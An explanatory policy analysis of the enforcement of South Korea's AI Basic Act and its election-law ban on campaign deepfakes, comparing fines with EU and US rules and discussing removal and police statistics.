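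The reply is convincing for a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The injury is obvious, the car is a product, and Korean law can presume a defect if the victim shows that the accident happened in normal use, had a cause within the maker's control, and would not ordinarily happen without a defect. The reply is much weaker for the rejected job applicant, who may not know that AI made the decision, has no access to the records that Article 34 requires, and would struggle to value the loss of a job that might have gone to someone else anyway. Accidents involving AI agents fall in between. The loss may be clear, but the model, the service and the user's instructions may each have contributed to it, and the companies hold most of the logs.

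양 finds rights over AI decisions in the Personal Information Protection Act, but they help only a little because they mainly cover fully automated decisions. The Safety Institute plans to open an online portal as early as the start of 2027, where people can report harm and be referred to the responsible agency. A referral helps people who do not know where to turn, but it does not compensate them.

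The American state laws offer no better model, because they rely on the authorities for enforcement rather than on claims by injured people. EU law goes further. The AI Act lets people complain to the authorities, and people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions will be able to demand an explanation from the deployer. A revised EU product liability directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

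Korea could add a similar disclosure rule to its Product Liability Act and specify that the Act covers software. That would help people who suffer physical injury or property damage. Job and loan applicants would gain more from a right to an explanation that also applies when an employee signs off on the AI's recommendation. Both changes would amend existing statutes, the approach the National AI Strategy Committee prefers.

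## Investigations, fines and the first year of the Basic Act

The AI Basic Act gives injured people no claim of their own, so enforcement depends on the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company, order it to stop or correct a violation, and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). But it suspended these powers from the day the Act took effect, except for serious cases. There is no known public report of an investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act between 22 January and 8 December 2026.

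### From a complaint to a corrective order

Article 40 lets the science minister open a fact-finding investigation after discovering or suspecting a violation, or after receiving a report or complaint. According to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), an investigation can cover the labelling of AI output, the safety duties for very large systems and the duties for high-impact AI. Officials can demand documents and inspect the company's premises. If they find a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

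Suppose the start-up with the illustration app lets customers export photorealistic pictures without any label. Someone complains, officials ask the company how it marks its files, and the minister orders it to add a visible label. The start-up changes its export function and pays no fine. Pictures that customers have already exported stay unlabelled because the start-up no longer controls them.

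Members of the public will struggle to report the worst violations, because a complainant has to know that AI made the picture and which service produced it, and the missing label should have told them both. Competitors, journalists and the app's own customers can report these violations more easily. The ministry could also test services without waiting for a complaint.

### Only three breaches lead to a fine

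Article 43 allows a fine when an operator fails to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, when a foreign company fails to appoint a required local representative, or when a company ignores a corrective order. Shin & Kim and Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* list the same three grounds. For every other duty, the ministry has to investigate and issue an order before it can fine anyone.

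| Breach | Can the ministry fine the company at once? |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service uses AI, Article 31(1) | Yes |
| No label on generative output, Article 31(2) | No, only if the company ignores an order |
| No clear disclosure of a deepfake, Article 31(3) | No, only if the company ignores an order |
| No risk management for high-performance AI, Article 32 | No, only if the company ignores an order |
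| No review of whether a system is high-impact, Article 33 | No, and Article 43 does not list this breach |
| No risk plan or human oversight for high-impact AI, Article 34 | No, only if the company ignores an order |
| No assessment of effects on basic rights, Article 35 | No, the Act only encourages the assessment |
| No local representative, Article 36 | Yes |

A company that fails to label generative AI can be fined up to 30 million won only if it also disobeys an order. News reports often simplify this. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), for example, gives failure to label as a breach that could bring the fine. Seungmin Helen Lee counts four grounds for penalties, but one applies to committee members who leak sensitive information, not to companies.

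A short calculation shows how much the extra step weakens the labelling duty. Let p be the chance that the ministry discovers a violation and q the chance that the company then ignores the order:

- Expected fine for a missing advance notice: at most p × 30 million won
- Expected fine for a missing label: at most p × q × 30 million won

If the ministry discovers one violation in ten, the expected fine for a missing notice is at most 3 million won. A company that intends to obey any order has a q of zero, so its expected fine for a missing label is also zero, however good the ministry is at finding violations. It can wait for an order before spending anything on labels, though it then risks some bad publicity and the cost of changing its product in a hurry.

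The fines are hard to defend as a ranking of harms. A company can be fined immediately for breaching a duty that it could meet with a sentence in its terms of use, but not for failing to disclose deepfakes, even though that disclosure matters far more to people outside the service. The same gap exists for high-impact AI. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) confirms that a company with no risk plan or human oversight faces a fine only after it has failed to follow a formal order.

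One reasonable argument for issuing an order before a fine is that many of the labelling rules are vague. The ministry should not fine a game studio for guessing wrong about whether its screenshots need a mark, and it can use an order to explain what it expects. This argument does not apply to a service that knowingly exports unlabelled deepfakes of real people. The Assembly could keep the order for borderline cases and allow an immediate fine for deliberate or repeated breaches of Article 31(3).

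For large foreign companies, the small size of the fine is as much of a problem as the procedure. A company with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a representative if it has no Korean office, but the maximum fine for refusing is 0.003 per cent of that revenue. Hiring a competent representative may well cost more. Smaller foreign app developers do not need a representative, and KoreaTechDesk, a start-up news site, describes them as beyond the reach of Korean enforcement. The Act applies to them if they serve Korean users, but the ministry would have trouble delivering an order to them, let alone collecting a fine.

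### The grace period and its exceptions

The ministry first promised the grace period on 17 September 2025, when it set out its plans for the enforcement decree. It would defer fines for at least a year and offer companies consulting and financial support in the meantime, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

Shin & Kim write that the suspension covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. A fine requires a corrective order, which in turn requires an investigation. During 2026, an operator that left its deepfakes unlabelled was breaking the law, but the ministry would not normally begin the procedure that leads to a penalty.

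There are exceptions, but published descriptions of them are brief. The International Trade Administration refers only to "exceptional" cases. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry would still investigate and fine companies over severe human rights violations or major harm to society. Neither source specifies, for example, how many people a deepfake would have to reach, or whether one badly harmed victim would be enough. The ministry has wide discretion, and companies and victims have little basis for predicting how it will use it.

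An early case that might have qualified for an exception arose in January 2026, the month the Act took effect, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let people turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. Lee uses the case to show how little the Act could do for the victims. It would have required a watermark on the pictures, and the maximum fine was 30 million won. Even this overstates the Act's power, since xAI could have been fined only if it had refused a ministry order to add the watermark. Criminal and data protection law are better suited to such cases, because a labelled picture still humiliates the person in it.

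The minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027. On 8 December 2026, ETNews reported that the grace period would end in January and that the government had not yet decided whether to extend it. On the day the Act took effect, a ministry spokesperson said that officials would consider a longer period if industry conditions at home and abroad justified it, according to Ynetnews.

The duties still apply during the suspension, and if a violation continues into February 2027, the ministry could investigate it then. Companies are less certain about violations that began and ended in 2026. The ministry could remove that uncertainty by announcing that it will not investigate them. It would give up little by doing so, because it has collected no cases to pursue.

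### What the support desk and the survey can show

Because there is no enforcement record, the evidence on how companies have responded is indirect. The largest share comes from the ministry's support desk, which opened on 22 January at the offices of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association in Seoul. Its staff include legal and technical experts who helped draft the decree.

The desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, or about 56 a month. Of these, 212 (46 per cent) concerned transparency and 117 (25 per cent) concerned whether a system was high-impact, ETNews reported. Labelling therefore seems to be the part of the Act that most companies encounter, and many still seemed unsure about high-impact AI months after the ministry published its guideline.

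The number of questions to the desk does not show how many companies comply. A single company may have asked many questions, while companies unaware of the Act would have asked none. Careful operators are also more likely to call than careless ones, so the desk probably hears little from the companies that most concern regulators. These questions are separate from the reports and complaints that can trigger an investigation under Article 40. The number of complaints would better indicate suspected violations, but ETNews does not report it.

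The enquiries about high-impact AI point to a legal problem that will outlast the grace period. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" impact. Because who has duties depends on this term, Sun wants the Assembly or the government to define it in the Act or a binding decree rather than in a ministry notice. Otherwise, a company that receives an order could argue in court that it was never an operator of high-impact AI.

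The other widely cited figure comes from Startup Alliance's December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, in which only 2 per cent said they had drawn up a plan to respond to the Act and were preparing. Participants at a National Assembly round table heard the results in January.

Other sources describe that figure more broadly than ETNews does. Lee writes that 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply, and KoreaTechDesk writes that only 2 per cent had prepared formal compliance frameworks. A start-up with no written plan might still have had very little to do, for instance because its chatbot already carried an AI notice. Others may have been waiting for the transparency guideline, which the ministry did not publish until 21 January.

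The sample is also small, since two per cent of 101 companies is only two. If the 101 were a random sample of Korean AI start-ups, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Even the top of that range is low, so the survey is fair evidence that few start-ups had begun to prepare by the end of 2025. It did not cover large companies, and it is too old to show how ready start-ups are for sanctions in 2027. Startup Alliance also campaigns for lighter rules, so a second survey by another organisation would be useful.

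During the Act's first year, nobody appears to have published a count of the services that label their output. Such a count would not be difficult to make. Researchers could ask each of the 50 generative services with the most Korean users for a cartoon, a photorealistic picture, a voice recording and a text, and export the files. They could then check whether the service gave advance notice, whether the deepfakes carried a label that people can recognise, and whether the other files had at least a machine-readable mark. Invisible watermarks would be the hardest to check, because only the developer may have the software to detect them.

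The ministry may not need to lift the suspension to do this. The grace period concerns investigations under Article 40, while KLRI's list of articles shows that Article 38 covers surveys, statistics and indicators. A survey that named no companies would fit the ministry's policy of guidance. It would also give the government better evidence than enquiry totals and a year-old poll when it decides whether to extend the grace period.

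### Whether to extend the suspension

On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension. The request was among 169 regulatory proposals it sent to the finance ministry, a presidential committee and the office that coordinates government policy. The federation argues that the government should clarify the rules before it punishes anyone for breaking them. It says the criteria for transparency are unclear and the notice on the duties of high-impact operators is not yet final, ETNews reported.

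An AI developer quoted in the federation's report said that a company that builds its systems around today's provisional standards may have to rebuild them when the standards change. Small companies find this hardest because they often have no legal or compliance staff, and the Act makes no general exception for them. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of Startup Alliance, said in January that founders felt "a bit of resentment" at having to go first.

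The timetable supports the employers' argument about high-impact AI. In September, Seoul Shinmun reported that the ministry was aiming to publish its revised high-impact guideline in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest. Sanctions could therefore begin in the same month as the new guideline, or several months before it. Amendments to the labelling rules are also before the Assembly. The Federation of Korean Industries, another business group, proposed 19 changes to the Act in October, according to Busan Ilbo. One of its complaints is that the same rules apply to AI that companies use only internally and AI for outside customers. The ministry's guideline already exempts much internal use, but it does not bind courts, so the federation has some reason to want the law itself changed.

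The case for a longer suspension is much weaker for the rest of the Act. Articles 40 and 43 already protect companies from most of the danger employers warn about, which is being fined under unclear rules. A company that misunderstands the labelling rules will receive an order before a fine. The only transparency duty that carries an immediate fine is the notice that a service runs on AI, which is among the easiest duties in the Act to understand.

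Civil society groups, by contrast, object that the Act protects users too little and imposes too few consequences for violations, according to Lee's summary. The grace period removes even those consequences. The National Human Rights Commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes, and it fears that companies will escape duties they ought to have. Employers object to the same vague rules because they fear that companies will be penalised for honest mistakes.

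Lee, who advises organisations on cyber risk, proposes a middle course in which the government would publish a timetable for enforcing the Act in phases instead of extending the grace period. She would also have the Assembly raise the maximum fine, because 30 million won means little to most medium-sized and large companies. The Assembly has shown little interest in raising the fine so far. 안 describes some bills from summer 2026 that would add duties and others that would relax them, but he mentions none that would raise the fine.

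The government has responded that guidance must come first. Bae Kyung-hoon of the science ministry described the Act as a foundation for safe and responsible growth, not a tool for punishment, according to KoreaTechDesk. A ministry spokesperson said the priority was "a smooth transition, not enforcement". In January, President Lee Jae Myung also asked policymakers to listen to the industry and give start-ups enough support. More recently, the government has promised clearer rules. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said on 6 November that consistent legislation built around the Act should let companies plan ahead and reassure the public, ETNews reported.

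심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presented Korea's first year, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, as an example for other countries. AWS sells AI services in Korea and benefits from lenient enforcement, so its praise is weak evidence that the policy has protected anyone. Park is more critical of the ministry, arguing that it used lower-level rules to change the logic of the Act because it did not want to amend the statute. The grace period fits that pattern, since it postponed the sanctions without a vote in the Assembly.

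Guidance was a sensible priority in January, when companies had seen the final transparency guideline for only one day. By December, this approach had a drawback that the government rarely mentions. Each corrective order would show other companies how the ministry interprets the Act, but it issued none that year. Delaying enforcement has therefore added to the uncertainty that employers cite as a reason for delay.

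The ministry could resume investigations and orders in January 2027 and postpone only the fines. Companies would then get binding answers about real products without risking a penalty, and the public would get labels on services that now lack them. It would be fair to wait on high-impact AI until the revised guideline has been out for a few months. There is less reason to wait on deepfakes, because the basic duty has been clear since the Act passed in December 2024.

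### One company under Korean and EU penalties

A technology company with an annual worldwide turnover of 1 trillion won that failed to label its deepfakes would face a maximum fine of 30 million won in Korea, and only if it ignored an order. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching the transparency rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, the higher figure would be 3 per cent, or 30 billion won. That is a thousand times the Korean maximum, and the EU authorities would not have to issue an order first.

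The gap is wider still for the most serious breaches. If the same company used an AI practice that the EU bans, it could face a fine of up to 70 billion won, which is 7 per cent of its turnover. Korea has no equivalent fine, because the Basic Act does not ban any AI practices.

For a very small company, the EU's maximum fine is no higher than Korea's. The EU caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. For a labelling breach the percentage is 3 per cent, so a start-up with a turnover of 1 billion won would risk at most 30 million won, the same as in Korea. Korea's flat maximum becomes trivial as companies grow. This undermines the common objection that higher penalties would hurt start-ups. If the Assembly replaced the flat maximum with a percentage of turnover, it could make the fine large enough to matter to a global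 developer without raising it for a start-up with five employees, and could even lower it for the smallest companies.

These are maximum fines, and regulators usually impose less. EU authorities must consider how serious a breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated. A first fine for a missing label would probably be a small fraction of 30 billion won, but even one per cent of that maximum would be ten times the most Korea could impose.

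### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the EU's transparency duties took effect and the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. National authorities handle most breaches of the transparency rules. ZDNet Korea's report on the start of enforcement, published the next day, describes the powers but mentions no company under investigation and no fine. Such cases usually take many months, so a first penalty within four months would be quick.

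The EU also delayed fines. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them, which is as long as Korea's minimum grace period. But the EU wrote the date into its law, so developers knew when they could first be fined. Korean companies knew only that they had "at least" a year, and six weeks before it ended they still did not know whether they would get more.

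When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, the law firm Hwawoo warned clients that only the deadline had moved, and advised them to use the time to classify and document their systems. A new EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent still took effect on 2 December 2026. A service like the January version of Grok would now face that ban in Europe, while Korea's Basic Act would require it to add a label.

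The European rules may still influence Korean enforcement. Law professor Kyoungjin Choi told ZDNet Korea that he saw little immediate effect on Korean companies, but that the government might consult the EU's detailed standards when it amends the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. Clearer standards would make Korean orders easier to write and harder to challenge.

### Penalties in the US states

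American states set their fines per violation. California's AI Transparency Act carries a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a five-day breach costs $25,000, already more than the Korean maximum. In Korea, the fine for ignoring an order does not grow with time.

California's law on the largest AI developers, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, but dozens of times higher than Korea's maximum.

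Texas has the procedure most like Korea's. Its attorney general must notify a company of an alleged violation and give it 60 days to fix it before suing. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be fixed. This distinction would be useful in Korea because a company can easily add a missing notice to a sign-up page but cannot recall an unlabelled deepfake that thousands of people have already shared.

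These state laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. Texas's law and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act followed in August, and New York's law has yet to take effect. In August 2025, Colorado postponed the start of its law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Park notes. So far, state authorities have relied more on older consumer law. In 2024, for example, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over claims about the accuracy of its AI product for hospitals, based on a general ban on deceptive trade practices rather than an AI statute.

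US state AI laws also give officials little power to stop a dangerous system while it is running. Perez finds that they impose duties to report, assess or disclose. The most drastic US intervention of 2026 was federal and relied on export controls. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned only on 1 July, and losing its best products for nearly three weeks would cost a developer more than most fines.

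Korea's corrective order could in principle have a similar effect, because the minister can tell a company to stop a violation as well as correct it. An order to stop exporting unlabelled video would hurt a video service far more than a fine of 30 million won. But a company that makes more than 30 million won from the feature could decide to pay the fine and carry on. Perez points out that an older Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, also provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. In his survey of 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, and none fully specified who should coordinate a shutdown or when the system could restart.

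## The ban on election deepfakes and its enforcement

Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act makes it a crime to make or share a realistic AI image, recording or video to help or harm a candidate in the last 90 days before a vote, even if it is labelled. The ban applies to people who only use AI tools, on whom the AI Basic Act places no duties. It has covered the general election of April 2024, the presidential election of June 2025 and the local elections of June 2026. Enforcement has led to thousands of removals and more than a hundred suspects, but there is very little case law.

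### From an official avatar to a ban

South Korea's first widely known election deepfake was "AI Yoon Suk-yeol", a video likeness of Yoon Suk Yeol that his own campaign used to address voters online during the race for the March 2022 presidential election. *전 세계 선거 딥페이크 27% 증가…한국, 누적 사례 세계 3위* (김, 2026) describes a count of press reports by the security company Surfshark, which also traces the first Korean case to a candidate, who campaigned with a deepfake avatar of himself in 2021.

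Before the 2022 vote, the National Election Commission (NEC) published a standard that allowed deepfake campaign videos if they were labeled and contained nothing false or defamatory, the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported.

In December 2023 the National Assembly replaced that approach with a ban. Members of the special committee on political reform had disagreed sharply about how far to restrict the technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. They compromised on a complete ban in the 90 days before an election and compulsory labels at other times. The press presented the law as the end of AI Yoon-style campaigning, as in The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned*.

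The committee's chair, Nam In-soon of the Democratic Party, gave a different reason, saying that false information in realistic synthetic video can distort voters' judgment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*. This is a good reason to ban a forged confession, but a weaker one for banning an avatar that a candidate's own campaign openly runs.

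The ban took effect on 29 January 2024. The 90-day period before the general election on 10 April had begun on 11 January, so the ban did not cover the first 18 days.

### What the label changes, and when

Under Article 82-8(1), nobody may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post a deepfake for election campaigning from 90 days before election day through election day. The Act defines deepfakes as virtual sounds, images, videos and similar material, made with AI or similar technology, that are hard to distinguish from reality. Outside this period, Article 82-8(2) allows people to campaign with deepfakes, but they must add a label, in the form the NEC prescribes, so that viewers can clearly recognise the material as artificial.

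For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the 90-day period began on 5 March. Suppose that in February a supporter of a mayoral candidate posts a realistic AI video of the candidate riding a tram line she promises to build. The post is legal if it has the proper label, but on 5 March it becomes illegal even with the label. In its casebook for the 2026 elections, the NEC therefore instructs people to delete older deepfakes from the internet before the period begins.

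| Campaign deepfake | Before the last 90 days | In the last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, nothing false | Legal | Crime |
| Unlabelled, nothing false | Breach of the labelling duty | Crime |
| Labelled, false claim about a candidate | Can be the crime of publishing false information | Crime, and possibly the false-information crime too |
| Unlabelled, false claim about a candidate | False-information crime with a heavier penalty | Crime, and possibly the false-information crime too |

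A label does not exempt a video from Article 250, the Act's older rule against false statements. If the tram video also falsely claimed that the candidate's opponent had taken a bribe from the builder, the supporter could still face prosecution.

A breach of the 90-day ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $6,600 to $33,000). A private citizen who posts one video can face a larger fine than a technology company can under the AI Basic Act, which sets a maximum of 30 million won. The minimum fine matters more for politicians, because under the election law, a winning candidate fined 1 million won or more for an election crime generally loses the seat. The normal minimum fine for a campaign deepfake is ten times that amount.

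The ban applies only to campaigning, which the Act defines as acts meant to get someone elected or defeated. Simply expressing an opinion about an election does not count. Courts judge the purpose from the voter's point of view, and the closer the vote, the more easily they can infer it. The casebook lists several uses of deepfakes that remain possible in the last 90 days, provided they do not turn into campaigning:

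- ordinary party activities
- appeals to vote that favour nobody
- some official forms of campaigning within a party's own primary
- reports by sitting members of the Assembly or local councils on their work

The last exception gives incumbents an advantage. A sitting member may use a realistic AI video to report on a bill, but a challenger has no work in office to report. Under the casebook, a supporter who makes such a video about the member's work is campaigning and breaks the law. The NEC can limit the advantage by treating reports that praise the member too openly as campaigning, but officials must then judge during the campaign how much praise is too much.

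### How realistic is too realistic

The ban's scope depends mostly on the phrase "hard to distinguish from reality". In April 2025 the NEC and the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization, an industry body, met web portals, online communities and chatbot companies. They interpreted the ban broadly, treating a video as illegal if there was any possibility that voters might misunderstand it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

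The 2026 casebook is more precise, though still strict. Officials should in effect imagine a voter who sees the clip once while scrolling. It doesn't matter whether someone could spot the fake by studying it closely, or by knowing about deepfakes or the events in question. A label makes no difference either, because the test concerns how the material looks and sounds.

The ban can cover cartoons. If someone combines a drawn character with a candidate's voice, officials consider the whole video, including what the voice says, where and to whom. The ban can apply even to a genuine recording of the candidate if the scene could pass for something that really happened. A talking cartoon cat with a politician's voice will usually be too absurd to pass for a real event, but a simple drawing over a plausible "leaked phone call" might.

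The ban does not cover text, including screenshots of chatbot text. A campaign can publish AI-written articles in the last week before an election without breaching Article 82-8, although false claims in them could still be a crime. The ban also does not cover ordinary photo editing by hand, because the NEC does not regard programs that a person operates directly as AI. An image made with the same program may be covered if the program's AI functions produced it, so two identical forgeries can have different legal consequences.

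Whether the ban applies to a picture can depend on whether AI made it. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports a dispute during the 2026 campaign over a photo posted on 13 May. It showed a man from behind, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He looked like Cho Kuk, who was running for election. If AI made the picture and the person who posted it was campaigning, the ban in Article 82-8 could apply, even though the picture shows only a man shopping. If it was a real photo of another man, the ban would not apply, even if the person who posted it wanted to mislead voters.

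Official warnings have sometimes been broader than the law. In April 2026 the interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, said that election campaigns using AI were illegal whether or not they were labelled, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). He was right about realistic video, because the 90-day period had begun. But a campaign could still use AI to write a speech or draw an obvious cartoon. People who follow the minister's statement will give up forms of campaigning that the Assembly chose not to ban.

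### One video from detection to the police

Suppose that on 20 May 2026 someone posts a realistic AI video that falsely shows a candidate for mayor of Busan announcing her withdrawal.

NEC staff may find a deepfake video themselves. A photograph in the Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation* (2024) shows officials in Daegu searching online content for violations two months before the 2024 vote. But the candidate's team will probably see the video first and report it. If the video circulates only in private group chats, the NEC may learn of it late or never. *Deepfakes, real votes* describes such closed spaces as a limit on enforcement.

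Next, the commission has to establish that AI made the video. Since 2024, its staff have first looked and listened for signs of manipulation, then run detection software, and then consulted outside AI specialists if they still had doubts. Officials must also decide whether the video is realistic enough and whether its purpose was to influence the election. These are legal questions that the software cannot settle, but both are easy to decide in this case.

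The commission can then ask the website or the person who posted the video to delete it. It can also ask an internet service provider to stop or restrict its transmission. Under Article 82-4, recipients must comply with these requests without delay. The candidate can also send her own request. If the website ignores it, she can notify the local election commission in writing, and the commission can then make a binding request.

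A website that removes the video must tell the person who posted it that the commission requested the removal and that they can object. They have three days to file an objection with that same commission. No court has to approve the removal first. This makes sense when a video falsely shows a candidate withdrawing two weeks before the vote, since a court ruling after the election would be useless. But a lawful parody can also disappear for the decisive days of a campaign because an official misread it.

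If the offence is serious, the commission can go beyond removal and issue a warning, ask the police to investigate or, as the most serious step, file a criminal complaint. For the 2026 elections, the Busan commission filed 16 complaints, requested 10 investigations and issued 127 warnings, according to 주 (2026), in *부산시선관위, 6.3 지방선거 관련 26건 고발·수사 의뢰*. Most of the offenders it acted against therefore received only a warning. However, these figures cover every kind of election offence, including illegal gifts and photographed ballots, so they do not show how the commission treats deepfakes in particular.

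The person behind the Busan video could face harsher punishment, because the clip is false and clearly meant to take votes away from a candidate. The police would investigate and decide whether to send the case to prosecutors, who generally have only six months from election day to bring charges.

### What is known about the detection software

The government introduced a new detection model for the 2026 elections. *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the interior ministry helped develop it. The National Forensic Service demonstrated the model in Seoul on 10 March, five days into the 90-day period. There is no known public figure for its accuracy on real campaign material. Compressed, cropped and reposted clips are usually harder to judge than clean test files.

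Even a published accuracy rate would need careful reading, because the reliability of a positive result depends on what officials feed into the software. Take an imaginary tool that detects 90 per cent of deepfakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips:

- Officials scan 100,000 election clips, of which 1,000 are deepfakes. The tool correctly flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine clips. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct.
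- Officials check 1,000 clips that people have reported, of which 500 are deepfakes. The tool correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 25. About 95 per cent of its alarms are correct.

The same tool would be useful to an official checking a suspicious clip but a poor basis for automatic removals across a whole platform. This is the best argument for keeping specialists in the process. It is also a reason for the NEC to publish both error rates and the number of removals it reversed after an objection, since nobody outside the commission can otherwise tell how many genuine videos it has taken down.

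### Removals rose 27-fold in a year

The NEC made 388 requests to delete deepfakes during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election, according to ETNews. Reports on the 2026 local elections give police figures instead, so the national count of removals for that vote is unclear.

| Election | NEC deletion requests | People the police investigated | People the police sent to prosecutors |
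|---|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | 388 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | No known national figure | 87 | 26 |

Some of the rise between 2024 and 2025 must be real, because image generators had become much easier to use. In spring 2025 many Koreans were turning their profile pictures into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. On 23 April the NEC cited that trend when it warned voters that posting AI images for campaigning could be a crime, 한국법률일보 reported. One of its examples was a supporter who makes a synthetic recording of a favourite candidate's voice and posts it with an endorsement. Many people who did this probably did not know it was illegal.

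The commission also stepped up its monitoring, running special response teams at its headquarters and regional offices from 9 April 2025. If nearly all the requests came after that date, the teams made about 190 a day, compared with roughly five a day in 2024. The broad interpretation the NEC gave web portals that month would have raised the number further.

The total also doesn't measure how many different deepfakes there were. If 200 people repost one video, the commission may have to request 200 deletions. Surfshark found only 16 Korean election deepfakes in press reports from 2021 to September 2026, the third-highest total among 46 countries, after the United States with 87 and India with 19. The company sells security products, and its count depends on what journalists notice. Still, the gap between 16 and 10,510 suggests that most of what the NEC removes is too minor or too repetitive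 to make the news.

Few of the removals led to further action. In May 2025, the commission filed its first criminal complaint over deepfake campaigning. The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* describes ten videos on YouTube channels with large audiences, in which AI-generated women presented news-style items to promote or damage particular candidates. The accused were also suspected of spreading deepfakes that showed candidates in a bad light. Viewers could mistake the AI-generated presenters for real journalists, although they did not impersonate anyone.

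In December 2025 a local election commission in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won (about $3,400) each for not labelling their deepfakes. These are the first known fines under the labelling duty. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) calls them the first enforcement of the law, but the May complaint came seven months earlier.

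### Why 87 suspects do not mean three times as many deepfakes

The police investigated 87 people over deepfake campaigning in the 2026 local elections and sent 26 of them (30 per cent) to prosecutors, according to 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. For the presidential election a year earlier, they investigated 26 people and sent three (12 per cent) to prosecutors.

Part of the increase reflects a change in who investigates. After a reform of criminal procedure, 2026 was the first election in which the police alone handled all election crime, so their statistics now include cases that prosecutors would once have investigated themselves. The police also assigned 2,096 officers in 279 stations to election crime from 3 February. They investigated 8,192 people for election offences of all kinds, twice as many as in the previous local elections. Only about 1 per cent were deepfake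 suspects.

The prime minister also brought forward the usual pre-election meeting of ministers by more than a month because of the threat from AI-made fake news, according to the government's press release of 14 April 2026. Police officers who know that AI-made fake news is a government priority are more likely to record a doctored photo as a deepfake case, where a few years earlier they might have recorded it as an ordinary smear.

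The figures also depend on complaints. By election day, the police had dealt with 4,191 suspects for all election offences. Complaints and accusations to the police brought in 56 per cent of them and other reports from the public another 25 per cent, according to 장 (2026) in *선거사범 4191명 단속...8명 구속*. Election commissions referred 10 per cent, and the police found the remaining 9 per cent themselves. If deepfake cases follow the same pattern, their number depends heavily on how many candidates and supporters complain to the police.

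A comparison between 2025 and 2026 is difficult even without these changes. The 2025 presidential election was one national race with a handful of candidates. Millions of people could see the same fake, and journalists and rival campaigns would examine it within hours. In the 2026 local elections, voters chose governors, mayors, councillors and education superintendents in thousands of separate contests. A fake video of a county council candidate might reach only a few hundred people. But each contest had its own candidates, local grudges and possible complainants, so there would probably be more suspects in 2026 even if each contest had fewer deepfakes.

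The 2025 campaign was also shorter than the 2026 one. The 2025 election followed President Yoon's removal from office on 4 April, which left only 60 days to campaign. In 2026 the parties knew the date years in advance, so the full 90 days applied.

By election day 2026, the police had 51 suspects in 32 cases, 장 reports. Sixteen cases involved video, 15 involved images and one involved sound. Fake audio is easy to make, so there may be only one case because listeners rarely recognise it or because it circulates in private messages. Korean campaigners may also simply prefer video and images. The police found the other 36 of the 87 suspects after the vote, too late for removing their posts to protect voters' decisions.

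### No known convictions

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a conviction or sentence under the 90-day ban. The police statistics cover cases only until they are referred to prosecutors, and a referral does not mean that a person is guilty or will stand trial.

The deadline for charging most offences connected with the 2026 elections passed on 3 December, so prosecutors should have decided by then whether to charge the 26 suspects. Under the election law, trial courts must rule within six months of a charge, so most first judgments would be due by the summer of 2027, although courts often miss such deadlines. Prosecutors should already have decided about the three suspects from the 2025 election, and could usefully publish the outcome.

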